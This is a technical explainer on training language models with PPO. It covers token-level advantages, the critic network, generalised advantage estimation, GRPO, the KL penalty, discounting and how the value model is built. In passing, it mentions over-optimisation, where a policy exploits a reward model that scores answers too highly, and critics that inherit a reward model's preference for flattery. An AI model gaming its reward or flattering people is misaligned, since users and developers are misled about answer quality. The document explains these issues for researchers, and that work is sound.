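# Training language models with a critic: token-level advantages, generalised advantage estimation and the cost of a separate value model

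## Background: how a reward at the end of an answer trains the tokens in it

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on answers that the model itself has written. The model samples an answer to a prompt, and a scoring procedure gives the answer a number, called the reward. An optimiser then adjusts the model's parameters to make high-reward answers more probable and low-reward answers less probable. OpenAI used this method to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, the assistant model described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Developers have since applied it to mathematics and to tasks in which a model uses software tools over many turns.

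A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a long answer may contain thousands of them. The reward is usually one number for the whole answer. Working out how much each token contributed to it is called the credit assignment problem. One solution is to train a second network, the critic, which predicts from each partial answer how much reward the finished answer will get. If the prediction drops sharply after a particular token, that token was probably a mistake. The best-known algorithm of this kind is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) and tested on simulated robots and Atari games. Researchers later applied it to language models, where some of its terms have to be reinterpreted for text.

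### Text generation as a sequence of decisions

In reinforcement learning, an agent in one state takes an action and arrives in a new state. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) applies these terms to text. The state $s_t$ is the prefix, meaning the prompt plus all tokens written so far. The action $a_t$ is the next token. The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the language model, which has parameters $\theta$ and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The new state is the old prefix with the chosen token appended. Appending a given token to a given prefix always has the same result, so all the randomness in an answer comes from sampling tokens. A complete answer, or rollout, ends with a special end-of-sequence token. Because every answer ends, there is no mathematical need to discount later rewards relative to earlier ones, and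 most work on language models leaves the discount out.

A coarser description treats the whole answer as a single action. The InstructGPT paper describes its setup this way, and Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that many implementations do the same. Both descriptions give the same training objective, because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. But asking whether the fortieth token was a good choice only makes sense in the token-level description, and a critic is used to answer that question.

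### Where the reward comes from

In the older of the two common arrangements, the reward comes from a reward model, a network trained on human judgements. For InstructGPT, OpenAI asked labellers to rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt. It then trained a language model to output a single score for each answer, so that the difference between two scores matched the log odds of a labeller preferring one answer to the other. A difference of 1 corresponds to a preference probability of about 73%. These scores are an imperfect measure of what people want. The labellers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, and the reward models correctly predicted the preferences of labellers whose rankings were not in the training data about 70% of the time.

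For tasks with verifiable answers, a newer approach replaces the reward model with an automatic check. A typical rule, given in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), gives a reward of 1 if the final answer is equivalent to the reference answer and 0 otherwise.

Either way the reward normally arrives at the last token. Many setups add a small reward or penalty at every other token too, in order to keep the policy close to the model from which training started. A frozen copy of that model serves as the reference, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and each token receives

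$$r_t = -\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)},$$

with the outcome reward $R$ added at the final token. The name "KL penalty" comes from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, which is the average of this log ratio over the policy's own tokens. Suppose the policy gives a token a probability of 0.30 where the reference model gives it 0.10. The log ratio is about 1.1, and with $\beta = 0.05$ (the usual setting in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024)) the token costs 0.055. A token that the policy has made less probable than the reference model did earns a small bonus instead, but on average the term is a cost.

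OpenAI added the penalty to InstructGPT's training to limit over-optimisation, in which the policy finds answers that the reward model scores too highly. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) points out that the penalty also has the side effect of penalising long answers more, because the average penalty per token cannot be negative. At an average log ratio of 0.01 and the same $\beta$, an answer of 2,000 tokens loses a full point, the entire reward for a correct answer under a 0-or-1 check. This may be one reason why, as Lambert observes, many developers who train models to reason at length now switch the penalty off. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), on mathematical reasoning with tools, is a recent example.

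### The policy gradient, and why a baseline is harmless

Training aims to raise the expected reward $J(\theta)$, the average over all answers the policy might write. Nobody can enumerate those answers, but a standard identity ($\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$) turns the gradient of $J$ into an average that sampled answers can approximate:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \Psi_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right].$$

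The second factor is the direction in parameter space that makes token $a_t$ more probable after prefix $s_t$. The first, $\Psi_t$, is a number that sets how far to move in that direction, or in the opposite direction if it is negative. The simplest choice for $\Psi_t$ is the total reward of the answer. A slightly better choice is the reward from token $t$ onwards, since a token cannot affect what came before it. For language models this refinement achieves little, because if the only reward comes at the end, every token still gets the same number (apart from the KL terms).

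The resulting estimate is correct on average but very noisy. Training treats a good token in an answer that later goes wrong the same way as the error itself, and telling the two apart takes many samples. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, note that the problem gets worse as episodes get longer, because the effect of each action mixes with the effects of all the others.

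The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline $b(s_t)$ from the reward. As long as the baseline depends only on the prefix and not on the token chosen after it, the expected gradient stays the same. At any prefix $s$, the baseline contributes on average

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, b(s)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b(s) \sum_a \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b(s)\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0,$$

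because the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1 whatever the parameters are.

A two-token example shows how a baseline reduces noise. Suppose the policy chooses between tokens A and B with equal probability, and A leads to a reward of 10 and B to a reward of 11. The gradient with respect to B's logit (the raw score from which the model computes B's probability) should be 0.25. Without a baseline, a sample of B gives an estimate of 5.5 and a sample of A gives −5. These average to 0.25, but each is far from it. Subtracting a baseline of 10.5 from the reward makes both estimates exactly 0.25.

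The proof holds however poor the baseline is. A poor baseline makes the update noisier, but it does not push the policy in a wrong direction on average. A critic's errors are therefore fairly harmless when its predictions serve only as a baseline, but more serious when its predictions also replace part of the observed reward, as in most settings of generalised advantage estimation.

### Value and advantage

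The natural baseline is the reward that the policy can expect from the prefix it has reached. This is the value of the prefix, $V(s_t)$. If one also fixes the next token and then lets the policy continue as usual, the expected reward is $Q(s_t, a_t)$. The difference between them is the advantage:

$$A(s_t, a_t) = Q(s_t, a_t) - V(s_t).$$

For example, a prompt might ask for 47 + 38 + 25, with a reward of 1 for the correct total, 110. The policy has written "47 + 38 =", and 80% of its continuations end in the correct total, so the value is 0.80. The next token is "85" with probability 7/8 and the wrong "75" with probability 1/8. The chance of success is 90% after "85" and 10% after "75", since a few continuations correct the error. The advantage of "85" is then 0.90 − 0.80 = +0.10, and the advantage of "75" is 0.10 − 0.80 = −0.70. These advantages sum to zero when weighted by their probabilities,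 as the advantages at a given prefix always do.

If the policy goes on from "75" to write "75 + 25 = 100", the tokens in this second step are locally correct and barely change the chance of success, so their advantages are close to zero. Nearly all the blame falls on the one token where the answer went wrong, whereas the outcome reward alone would have treated the whole answer as a failure.

According to the 2015 paper by Schulman and colleagues, using the advantage as $\Psi_t$ gives almost the lowest possible variance. However, the true advantage is unknown. Sampling many continuations from a prefix gives an estimate of its value, but doing this at every token of every answer would take an enormous amount of computation. The critic, a network trained to output the value directly, needs less. In Lambert's example, a short answer ends with a reward of 0.73, and the critic's predictions rise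 from 0.45 at the first token to 0.73 at the last. Subtracting each prediction from the final reward gives the first token a credit of 0.28 and the last token none.

### PPO's clipped objective

Sampling answers from a large model is slow, so developers like to take several gradient steps on each batch of answers. After the first step, however, the policy is no longer quite the one that wrote them. PPO corrects for this with a ratio, $\rho_t$: the probability that the current policy gives to token $a_t$, divided by the probability that the same token had when the policy wrote the batch. The algorithm then maximises

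$$\mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big)\right].$$

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the interval from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$ with the nearest endpoint. Suppose $\epsilon = 0.2$ and a token had a probability of 0.10 when the policy wrote it. If its advantage is positive, the objective increases as the probability rises to 0.12, then stays flat. If its advantage is negative, the objective increases as the probability falls to 0.08, then stays flat. Taking the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms makes the rule one-sided. If a token with a positive advantage has fallen to 0.05 as a side effect of other updates, the unclipped term applies and the gradient still raises its probability. Clipping removes the incentive to move the probability too far on one batch, but the probability can still leave the interval.

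In 2017, Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the objective on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. With clipping at $\epsilon = 0.2$, the average score was 0.82. Without clipping or any other restraint, it was −0.39, lowered by a very bad result on one task. The networks were tiny, with two layers of 64 units, so the results are evidence that unrestrained reuse of data can be destructive, but much weaker evidence about the best $\epsilon$ for a language model. Clipping has no effect if a developer takes only one gradient step per batch, because the ratio is exactly 1 at the first step.

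Clipping and the KL penalty both restrain the policy. Clipping limits how far the policy moves within one batch from the version that generated that batch, while the KL penalty penalises its total drift since the start of training.

### The four networks

PPO with a reward model, the classic setup, involves four networks, and training updates two of them.

| Network | What it computes | Updated during reinforcement learning? |
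|---|---|---|
| Policy (actor) | Probabilities for the next token, given a prefix | Yes |
| Critic (value model) | Expected reward, given a prefix | Yes |
| Reward model | A score for a finished answer | No |
| Reference model | Next-token probabilities for the KL penalty | No |

In each round, the policy generates a new batch of answers. The reward model scores them, the reference model supplies the probabilities for the KL penalty, and the critic predicts a value at every token. The training program uses these numbers to compute an advantage for each token, then holds the advantages fixed while it updates the policy with the clipped objective and fits the critic to the observed rewards. Some setups need fewer than four networks. An automatic check can replace the reward model, and dropping the KL penalty removes the need for the reference model. With both changes, only the policy and the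 critic remain.

The critic and the reward model often have the same architecture, and OpenAI initialised InstructGPT's critic from the weights of its reward model, but the two do different jobs. The reward model scores a finished answer, and its score defines what counts as good. The critic predicts that score from an unfinished answer, minus any KL penalties still to come. The correct prediction changes during training, because the value of a prefix depends on how well the current policy would continue from it. In the example above, the value of the prefix ending in "75" would rise if the policy learned to recheck its sums, even though the text of the prefix is the same. Because the critic predicts the reward model's scores, it also reproduces that model's errors. If the reward model scores flattery too highly, even a perfectly accurate critic will assign high values to flattering openings.

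### GRPO

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), does without a critic. For each prompt the policy writes a group of $G$ answers (64 in that paper), which receive rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$, and the advantage of answer $i$ is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}.$$

With outcome rewards, every token of the answer receives this same number. If two answers out of eight are correct, each token in the correct ones gets about +1.73 and each token in the other six about −0.58, including the tokens of a wrong answer that came before its first mistake. If all eight are correct, or all eight wrong, the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. The group's average reward is in effect an estimate of the value of the prompt alone, and GRPO uses it as the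 baseline at every later prefix too. GRPO keeps PPO's clipped objective but moves the KL penalty out of the reward and into a separate term of the objective. A close relative, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), compares each answer's reward with the average of the others in its group and does not divide by the standard deviation. Because the baseline excludes the answer's own reward, RLOO meets the condition of the baseline proof exactly, but it too gives all tokens of an answer the same credit.

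## From value predictions to a credit for each token: generalised advantage estimation

GRPO estimates only the value of the prompt, whereas a critic predicts a value for every prefix. PPO needs a rule for combining those predictions with the reward, and it usually uses generalised advantage estimation (GAE). Schulman and colleagues presented GAE in a 2015 paper as a way of teaching simulated robots to walk. They acknowledge that papers from 1998 and 2009 had already proposed the formula, and they contributed a more general analysis of it.

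### The TD residual

From here on, $V(s_t)$ stands for the critic's prediction, which may differ from the true value. The simplest way to judge a token is to compare the predictions on either side of it. The temporal-difference residual, or TD residual, of token $a_t$ is

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

the reward received at that token plus the predicted value after it, minus the predicted value before it. Take $\gamma$, the discount factor, to be 1 for the moment. Once the answer has ended no further reward can come, so the value after the last token is 0. If the only reward is the outcome reward, the residual of every token except the last is just the change in the critic's prediction. The residual of the last token is the reward minus the final prediction.

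With an exact critic, the residual equals the advantage on average. In many environments it is still noisy, because the same action can lead to different states. In text, the chosen token determines the next prefix, so an exact critic's residual always equals the true advantage, as *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows for outcome rewards. In the earlier addition example, an exact critic's prediction would fall from 0.80 to 0.10 at the wrong "75", a residual of −0.70. Real critics are not exact, and each residual contains the errors of two predictions.

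### Looking further ahead

To rely less on the critic, one can look further ahead before using its prediction. The $k$-step estimate counts the rewards actually received over the next $k$ tokens and uses the critic only for what comes after them:

$$\hat{A}_t^{(k)} = \gamma^k V(s_{t+k}) - V(s_t) + \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} \gamma^i r_{t+i} = \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} \gamma^i \delta_{t+i}.$$

The second equality holds because every prediction between $V(s_t)$ and $V(s_{t+k})$ appears in the sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. Using a prediction in place of reward not yet observed is called bootstrapping. When the $k$ steps reach the end of the answer, no bootstrapping is needed, and the estimate is the observed reward minus $V(s_t)$.

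GAE does not choose a single $k$. It averages all the estimates, with weights that shrink by a factor $\lambda$ (between 0 and 1) at each step:

$$\hat{A}_t^{\text{GAE}} = (1-\lambda) \sum_{k \ge 1} \lambda^{k-1} \hat{A}_t^{(k)}.$$

The factor $1-\lambda$ makes the weights add up to 1. The series ends at the answer's last token. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) gives the finite version, in which the longest estimate takes all the remaining weight. With $D$ tokens left, counting the current one, that weight is $\lambda^{D-1}$.

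The average reduces to something much simpler. The residual $\delta_{t+l}$ is part of every estimate that looks more than $l$ steps ahead, and the weights of those estimates add up to $(1-\lambda)(\lambda^l + \lambda^{l+1} + \dots) = \lambda^l$. Therefore

$$\hat{A}_t^{\text{GAE}} = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}.$$

Separating the first term from the rest gives a recursion:

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\, \hat{A}_{t+1}, \qquad \text{with } \hat{A} = 0 \text{ after the last token.}$$

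A program can therefore start at the last token and work backwards. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that one such pass gives all the advantages once the critic's predictions are available. In verl, an open-source training library from ByteDance, a loop of a few lines does the calculation and skips tokens the model did not write, such as tool output. This arithmetic takes almost no compute compared with running the critic.

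### A four-token example

Suppose an answer has four tokens and earns a reward of 1. The critic predicts 0.5 for the prompt alone, 0.6 after the first token, 0.3 after the second and 0.8 after the third. The table gives the advantages at four settings of $\lambda$.

| Token | Predicted value before | Predicted value after | λ = 0 (TD residual) | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
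| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.44 | +0.5 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.0 | +0.36 | +0.4 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.8 | +0.5 | +0.6 | +0.69 | +0.7 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0 (answer over, reward 1) | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 |

At $\lambda = 0.5$ the backward pass starts with 0.2 for the last token. The third token gets 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, the second gets −0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0, and the first gets 0.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.1. The weighted average of the four $k$-step estimates for the first token is also 0.1. The estimates are 0.1, −0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and their weights are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125.

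According to the critic, the second token halved the chance of success, from 0.6 to 0.3. At $\lambda = 0$ its advantage is negative, so training makes it less probable. At $\lambda = 1$ its advantage is +0.4, so training makes it more probable, because the third token raised the chance of success again and the answer succeeded. The advantage is zero at $\lambda = 0.5$ and positive at any higher setting, including the common 0.95.

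### What the critic contributes at λ = 1

At $\lambda = 1$ the residuals add up without any weighting. All the predictions after $V(s_t)$ cancel, and only the reward and one prediction remain:

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \delta_{t+1} + \dots + \delta_T = R - V(s_t).$$

The second token's advantage is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and the low prediction that followed it has no influence on this number. That low prediction affects the next token instead, whose advantage is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. Subtracting the formula for one token from the formula for its neighbour gives an identity that Wang and colleagues use to study critics:

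$$\hat{A}_t - \hat{A}_{t+1} = V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

The second token gets 0.3 less credit than the third, which equals the fall in the prediction that the second token caused. If the same answer had earned 0, the four advantages would have been −0.5, −0.6, −0.3 and −0.8, each lower by 1 but with the same gaps between them. So at $\lambda = 1$ the reward shifts the credit of all the tokens by the same amount, and the critic alone determines how they differ. A critic that predicted the same value for every prefix of an answer to a given prompt would give every token equal credit, as GRPO does. If the critic predicts a rise in value where there was really a fall, it reverses the order of credit between the token that caused the change and the next one.

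Wang and colleagues show that when $\lambda < 1$, a token's advantage minus the next token's equals the predicted change in value minus $(1-\lambda)\hat{A}_{t+1}$. The second term is the later credit that no longer reaches the earlier token. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the second token's advantage is 0.6 below the third's, with 0.3 due to the fall in value and 0.3 to the lost credit.

### Bias and variance

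In this one answer, $\lambda = 1$ wrongly reinforces a token that halved the chance of success, but the error averages out over many answers. Suppose the critic is right that the chance of success was 0.6 before the second token and 0.3 after it. Then 30% of the continuations succeed and give the token +0.4, while 70% fail and give it −0.6. The average is −0.3, which is the true advantage. But the standard deviation is about 0.46, larger than the advantage, so the average over a few answers may easily have the wrong sign. At $\lambda = 0$, the token gets −0.3 every time.

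That consistency helps only if the critic is right. Suppose the critic predicts a value of 0.3 after the second token when the true value is 0.7, and its other predictions are correct. The token's true advantage is then 0.7 − 0.6 = +0.1, and its average credit at $\lambda = 1$ is the same. At $\lambda = 0$ it gets −0.3 in every answer, and sampling more answers does not help unless the critic improves. At $\lambda = 0.95$ the average is +0.08, but at $\lambda = 0.5$ it is −0.10, which has the wrong sign.

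Collecting the terms of the GAE sum shows how much each prediction matters. With an outcome reward $R$, no discounting and $n$ tokens still to come after token $t$,

$$\hat{A}_t = \lambda^{n} R + (1-\lambda)\sum_{j=1}^{n} \lambda^{j-1}\, V(s_{t+j}) - V(s_t).$$

The last term, $-V(s_t)$, is a baseline. It depends only on what came before the token, so by the earlier proof its errors add noise but no bias, whatever $\lambda$ is. The middle term contains the bootstrapped predictions, which are made after the token and whose errors can push the policy in a wrong direction. This term vanishes at $\lambda = 1$. At $\lambda = 0$ it consists of the next prediction alone, at full weight. At $\lambda = 0.95$ no single prediction has a weight above 0.05, so errors that vary randomly from one prefix to the next largely cancel, but persistent errors do not. If a confident-sounding claim makes the critic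 overestimate the value of all the prefixes that follow it, nearly the whole error can end up in the credit for making that claim.

Some errors cancel even at $\lambda = 0$. A critic that overestimates the value of every prefix by 0.1 still predicts the changes between prefixes correctly, so most residuals are unaffected. However, the advantage of the token that ends the answer comes out 0.1 too low, because the value after it is fixed at 0, and this discourages the policy from stopping. The critic's errors therefore affect the direction of the update only if they differ between choices of next token.

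Schulman and colleagues regard bias as more harmful than variance. Noise averages out with enough samples, whereas a biased gradient can prevent training from converging, or lead it to a policy that is not even locally the best. Wei and colleagues express the trade-off in terms of the batch size $B$, the number of answers or trajectories behind one update. The expected squared error of the gradient estimate is

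$$\lVert b \rVert^2 + \frac{\mathcal{V}}{B},$$

where $b$ is the bias and $\mathcal{V}$ is the variance of the estimate from a single trajectory. A larger batch reduces the second term and leaves the first as it is. The best $\lambda$ therefore depends on the batch size as well as on the critic.

In the 2015 robot experiments, intermediate values of $\lambda$ usually worked best. The best values were between 0.92 and 0.99 for balancing a pole on a moving cart, averaged over 21 runs, and between 0.96 and 0.99 for a simulated two-legged walker. When the task was to stand up from lying on the back, 0.96 and 1 performed about equally well. Setting $\lambda = 0$ introduced too much bias and performed poorly. These results are weak evidence for language models, because the robots received a reward at every timestep, while a language model usually receives its main reward once, at the end.

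Even so, 0.95 became a common choice for language models too, as *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes. In *Le Critique*, Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) advise against values below 1 in language-model training because of the bias, although they point out that a perfectly fitted critic would cause none. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* instead argues against $\lambda = 1$, on the grounds that it produces noise that grows in proportion to the length of the answer and may favour short answers whether or not they are correct. The claim about noise is consistent with the discussion above. The claim about short answers calls for more caution, because the analysis concerns a version of PPO's loss that averages over the tokens of each answer. Dividing by the length changes how much each answer counts, and the proof that $\lambda = 1$ is unbiased applies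 to the sum over tokens, not to that average.

### The discount factor

The formulas contain a second parameter, $\gamma$, which makes a reward that arrives $l$ tokens later count for only $\gamma^l$ as much. Schulman and colleagues used it to reduce noise by ignoring most of an action's effects beyond about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. It resembles $\lambda$ in the GAE sum, where the weights depend only on the product $\gamma\lambda$, but setting $\gamma$ below 1 causes bias even with a perfect critic, because it changes the quantity that the critic predicts. Setting $\lambda$ below 1 causes bias only if the critic is inaccurate. The best $\gamma$ in the robot experiments was accordingly closer to 1 than the best $\lambda$.

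For a language model, discounting would favour short answers. With $\gamma = 0.999$, a reward of 1 for a correct answer is discounted to about 0.37 at the first token if the answer has 1,000 tokens, and to about 0.14 if it has 2,000. *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs* (2025) gives this as the reason for the usual choice of $\gamma = 1$, which leaves $\lambda$ as the only control over bias and variance. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) suggests that a slight discount could still be a simple way to control length.

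*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) had tried this with GRPO. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, discounting shortened the answers of Qwen2.5 7B-Instruct by 22% and those of Llama 3 8B-Instruct by 13%, with no significant change in accuracy. The comparison slightly favours discounting, because for each model and dataset the researchers considered only the discount settings that matched or exceeded the undiscounted run's accuracy in training, and reported the one with the shortest answers.

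Different rewards may also need different discounts. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) gave each type of reward its own $\gamma$ in the advantage formula. A penalty for repetitive text worked better with a low $\gamma$, which concentrates the penalty on the tokens near the repetition. The reward for a correct answer needed a high $\gamma$. When it was too low, performance fell, and the model quickly abandoned approaches that did not seem to lead directly to an answer.

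### Adding the KL penalty

GAE can handle the KL penalty without modification because it allows a reward at any token. Suppose that in the four-token example the policy gives the third token about 7.4 times the probability that the reference model does. The log ratio is 2, so with $\beta = 0.05$ the penalty is 0.1. Suppose also that the other three tokens have no penalty and that the critic's predictions stay the same. The third residual falls from 0.5 to 0.4. At $\lambda = 0$, only the third token's advantage changes. At $\lambda = 1$, the advantages become 0.4, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.2, so the first two tokens also lose 0.1 each, although the policy and the reference model give them the same probability. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the effect of the penalty halves with each step back, and the advantages are 0.075, −0.05, 0.5 and 0.2.

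A later penalty can justifiably lower the advantages of earlier tokens, since those tokens led the policy to a prefix where it departs from the reference model. But if the penalty was coming anyway, the reduction doesn't reflect their quality. A critic that has learned to predict the penalty lowers its predictions for the earlier prefixes by the same amount, which cancels the reduction. With the penalty included, the identity for $\lambda = 1$ gives the advantage as the total reward from this token onwards minus the predicted value.

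### GAE as reward shaping

Schulman and colleagues also give a second interpretation of GAE. Reward shaping means adding extra rewards along the way to make a task easier to learn. Done carelessly, it changes which behaviour is best. In 1999, Ng and colleagues showed that it does no harm if the extra reward is the change in some function $\Phi$ of the state, known as a potential:

$$\tilde{r}_t = r_t + \gamma \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t).$$

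With $\gamma = 1$, later extra rewards cancel whatever the policy gains by moving to a state of high potential. If the potential after the end is set to 0, the extra rewards over a whole answer add up to $-\Phi(s_1)$, whichever tokens the policy chooses. They therefore leave every token's advantage unchanged.

If the potential is the critic's prediction, $\Phi = V$, the shaped reward $\tilde{r}_t$ is the TD residual. In the example, the single reward of 1 at the end becomes rewards of 0.1, −0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, one for each token. GAE is the sum of these shaped rewards with an additional discount $\lambda$.

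This explains why the additional discount can be useful. Without shaping, the effect of an early token on the reward appears only at the end, after many other tokens have added their own effects. With an exact critic, the whole effect appears as soon as the policy chooses the token. The later residuals then average zero whichever token it chose, so discounting them only reduces noise. With an approximate critic, only part of the effect appears immediately, and the discount removes some of the rest along with the noise. Schulman and colleagues put the cut-off at roughly $1/(1-\gamma\lambda)$ steps. With $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.95$ this is 20 tokens, so the final reward hardly reaches the early tokens of a long answer. Some developers now raise $\lambda$ as answers get longer.

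Shaping is guaranteed to do no harm with any potential, however inaccurate, provided that the credit gained from a rise in the potential is later cancelled in full. This condition holds at $\lambda = 1$. At a lower $\lambda$, a token that raises the critic's prediction gets the credit at once, but a cancellation many tokens later counts for little, so the critic's mistakes act as part of the reward.

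### Normalising the advantages

Before the policy update, most implementations also subtract the average advantage of all the tokens in the batch from each token's advantage, then divide the result by the standard deviation. The adjusted advantages have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, whether the task's rewards run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100.

If the example's four tokens were the entire batch, their advantages at $\lambda = 1$ would have an average of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.18. Normalisation would turn 0.5, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.2 into about +0.28, −0.28, +1.39 and −1.39. The second and fourth advantages become negative, so the update would discourage those two tokens instead of reinforcing them. In a real batch, with many successful and many failed answers, the average is normally much closer to zero, because the true advantages at any prefix average zero over the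 policy's choices. An average far from zero suggests that the critic's predictions are systematically too high or too low, and subtracting it partly corrects the baseline.

Dividing by the batch's standard deviation scales every advantage by the same factor, so it changes the size of the gradient but not its direction. GRPO instead divides by the standard deviation within each group, which, as Wei and colleagues note, gives some prompts more influence than others, depending on how much their rewards vary. Batch normalisation preserves the balance between prompts within a batch, but it enlarges the advantages when they are small, which can do harm if they are mostly noise.

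verl computes the critic's training target, which is the sum of the advantage and the predicted value, before it normalises the advantages. For the second token at $\lambda = 1$, the target is 0.4 + 0.6 = 1, the reward the answer earned. With the normalised advantage, the sum would have been about 0.32, which does not estimate anything the critic should predict.

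## How the critic is built and trained alongside the language model

GAE takes the critic's predictions as given. The critic is usually a language model with its last layer replaced. Developers must decide which weights it starts from, whether it shares any of them with the policy, and what it learns to predict. Many of today's defaults come from a few papers on training from human feedback that OpenAI published between 2019 and 2022.

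### The value head

At each position in a text, a language model computes a list of $d$ numbers called the hidden state. Its final layer converts the hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. To make a critic, developers remove this layer and attach a value head, which computes a single number:

$$V_\phi(s_t) = w \cdot h_t + b.$$

Here $h_t$ is the hidden state at the last token of the prefix $s_t$, $w$ is a list of $d$ learned weights, $b$ is a learned constant, and $\phi$ stands for all the critic's parameters. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used a version of GPT-2 with hidden states of 1,280 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so its output layer has about 64 million weights, while a value head for it needs only 1,281 parameters. The rest of the network, called the trunk, stays the same size.

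Each hidden state depends only on the tokens up to its own position. One pass over a finished answer therefore gives a prediction for every prefix, and no prediction uses tokens the policy wrote after that prefix.

### Sharing a trunk with the policy

The value head can also sit on the policy's own trunk, next to the output layer. This saves the memory for a second trunk, and one pass then gives both the token probabilities and the values. But the two tasks now train the same weights, usually through a combined loss

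$$L = L_{\text{policy}} + c\,L_V,$$

where $L_{\text{policy}}$ is the negative of PPO's clipped objective, $L_V$ is the critic's prediction error and the coefficient $c$ sets the balance between them. Let $g_\pi$ and $g_V$ be the gradients of the two losses with respect to the trunk's weights. A small gradient step of size $\eta$ changes the policy's loss by about

$$-\eta\left(\lVert g_\pi \rVert^2 + c\, g_\pi \cdot g_V\right).$$

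If the value gradient opposes the policy gradient strongly enough, the combined step makes the policy worse at its own task. The risk is greatest early in training, because an untrained critic makes large errors and the gradient of a squared error grows with the error. Even a value gradient at right angles to the policy gradient changes the hidden states from which the model computes its next-token probabilities, so the model's writing can drift for reasons unrelated to the reward. PPO's clipping does not prevent this, because it applies only to the policy loss.

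Lowering $c$ reduces the interference but slows the critic's learning. Blocking the value gradient at the head removes the interference, but the critic then has to rely on whatever information the policy's hidden states contain.

### What the early human-feedback papers chose

Ziegler and colleagues trained their 774-million-parameter GPT-2 to continue stories in a given style and to summarise texts. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reports that this GPT-2 policy shared a trunk with its critic. *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (ICLR Blogposts), a study of the code OpenAI released, likewise refers to the policy's value head. Ziegler and colleagues also tried to share a trunk between the policy and the reward model, but could not make it work. They had at most 60,000 human labels for the reward model and 2 million episodes for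 the policy, so the reward model either fell behind or overfitted. A critic does not have this problem, because it learns from the same answers as the policy.

Stiennon and colleagues, who trained models to summarise Reddit posts, gave the critic its own trunk because updates to a shared trunk could partly destroy the pretrained policy early in training. When they compared the two designs, the separate network reached a clearly higher reward. This is direct evidence for separation, but some of the gain may come from a better starting point rather than from protecting the policy, since only a separate critic can start from the reward model's weights.

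OpenAI kept the separate critic for InstructGPT but no longer matched its size to the policy's. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports using only reward models with 6 billion parameters, partly to save compute. Training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could also be unstable, which made it less suitable for initialising the critic. The critic started from the reward model, so it must also have had about 6 billion parameters, even when the policy had 175 billion.

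Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues later reproduced the summarisation work with openly available Pythia models and published their code (*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, 2024). They followed the 2020 design, in which the critic is a separate model initialised from the reward model.

| Work | Policy size (parameters) | Critic | Critic's starting weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | 774 million | Value head on the policy's trunk | The policy's own trunk |
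| Stiennon and colleagues | 1.3 and 6.7 billion | Separate, same size as the policy | Reward model |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | Up to 175 billion | Separate, about 6 billion (implied) | Reward model |
| Huang and colleagues | 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion | Separate, probably the same size as the policy | Reward model |

### Starting from the reward model or from the policy

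A reward model is a convenient starting point for the critic because it already outputs one number per position, and its output at the last token is the score the critic has to predict. Huang and colleagues, citing earlier work by Noukhovitch, write that initialising the critic this way can greatly improve the first gradients the policy receives.

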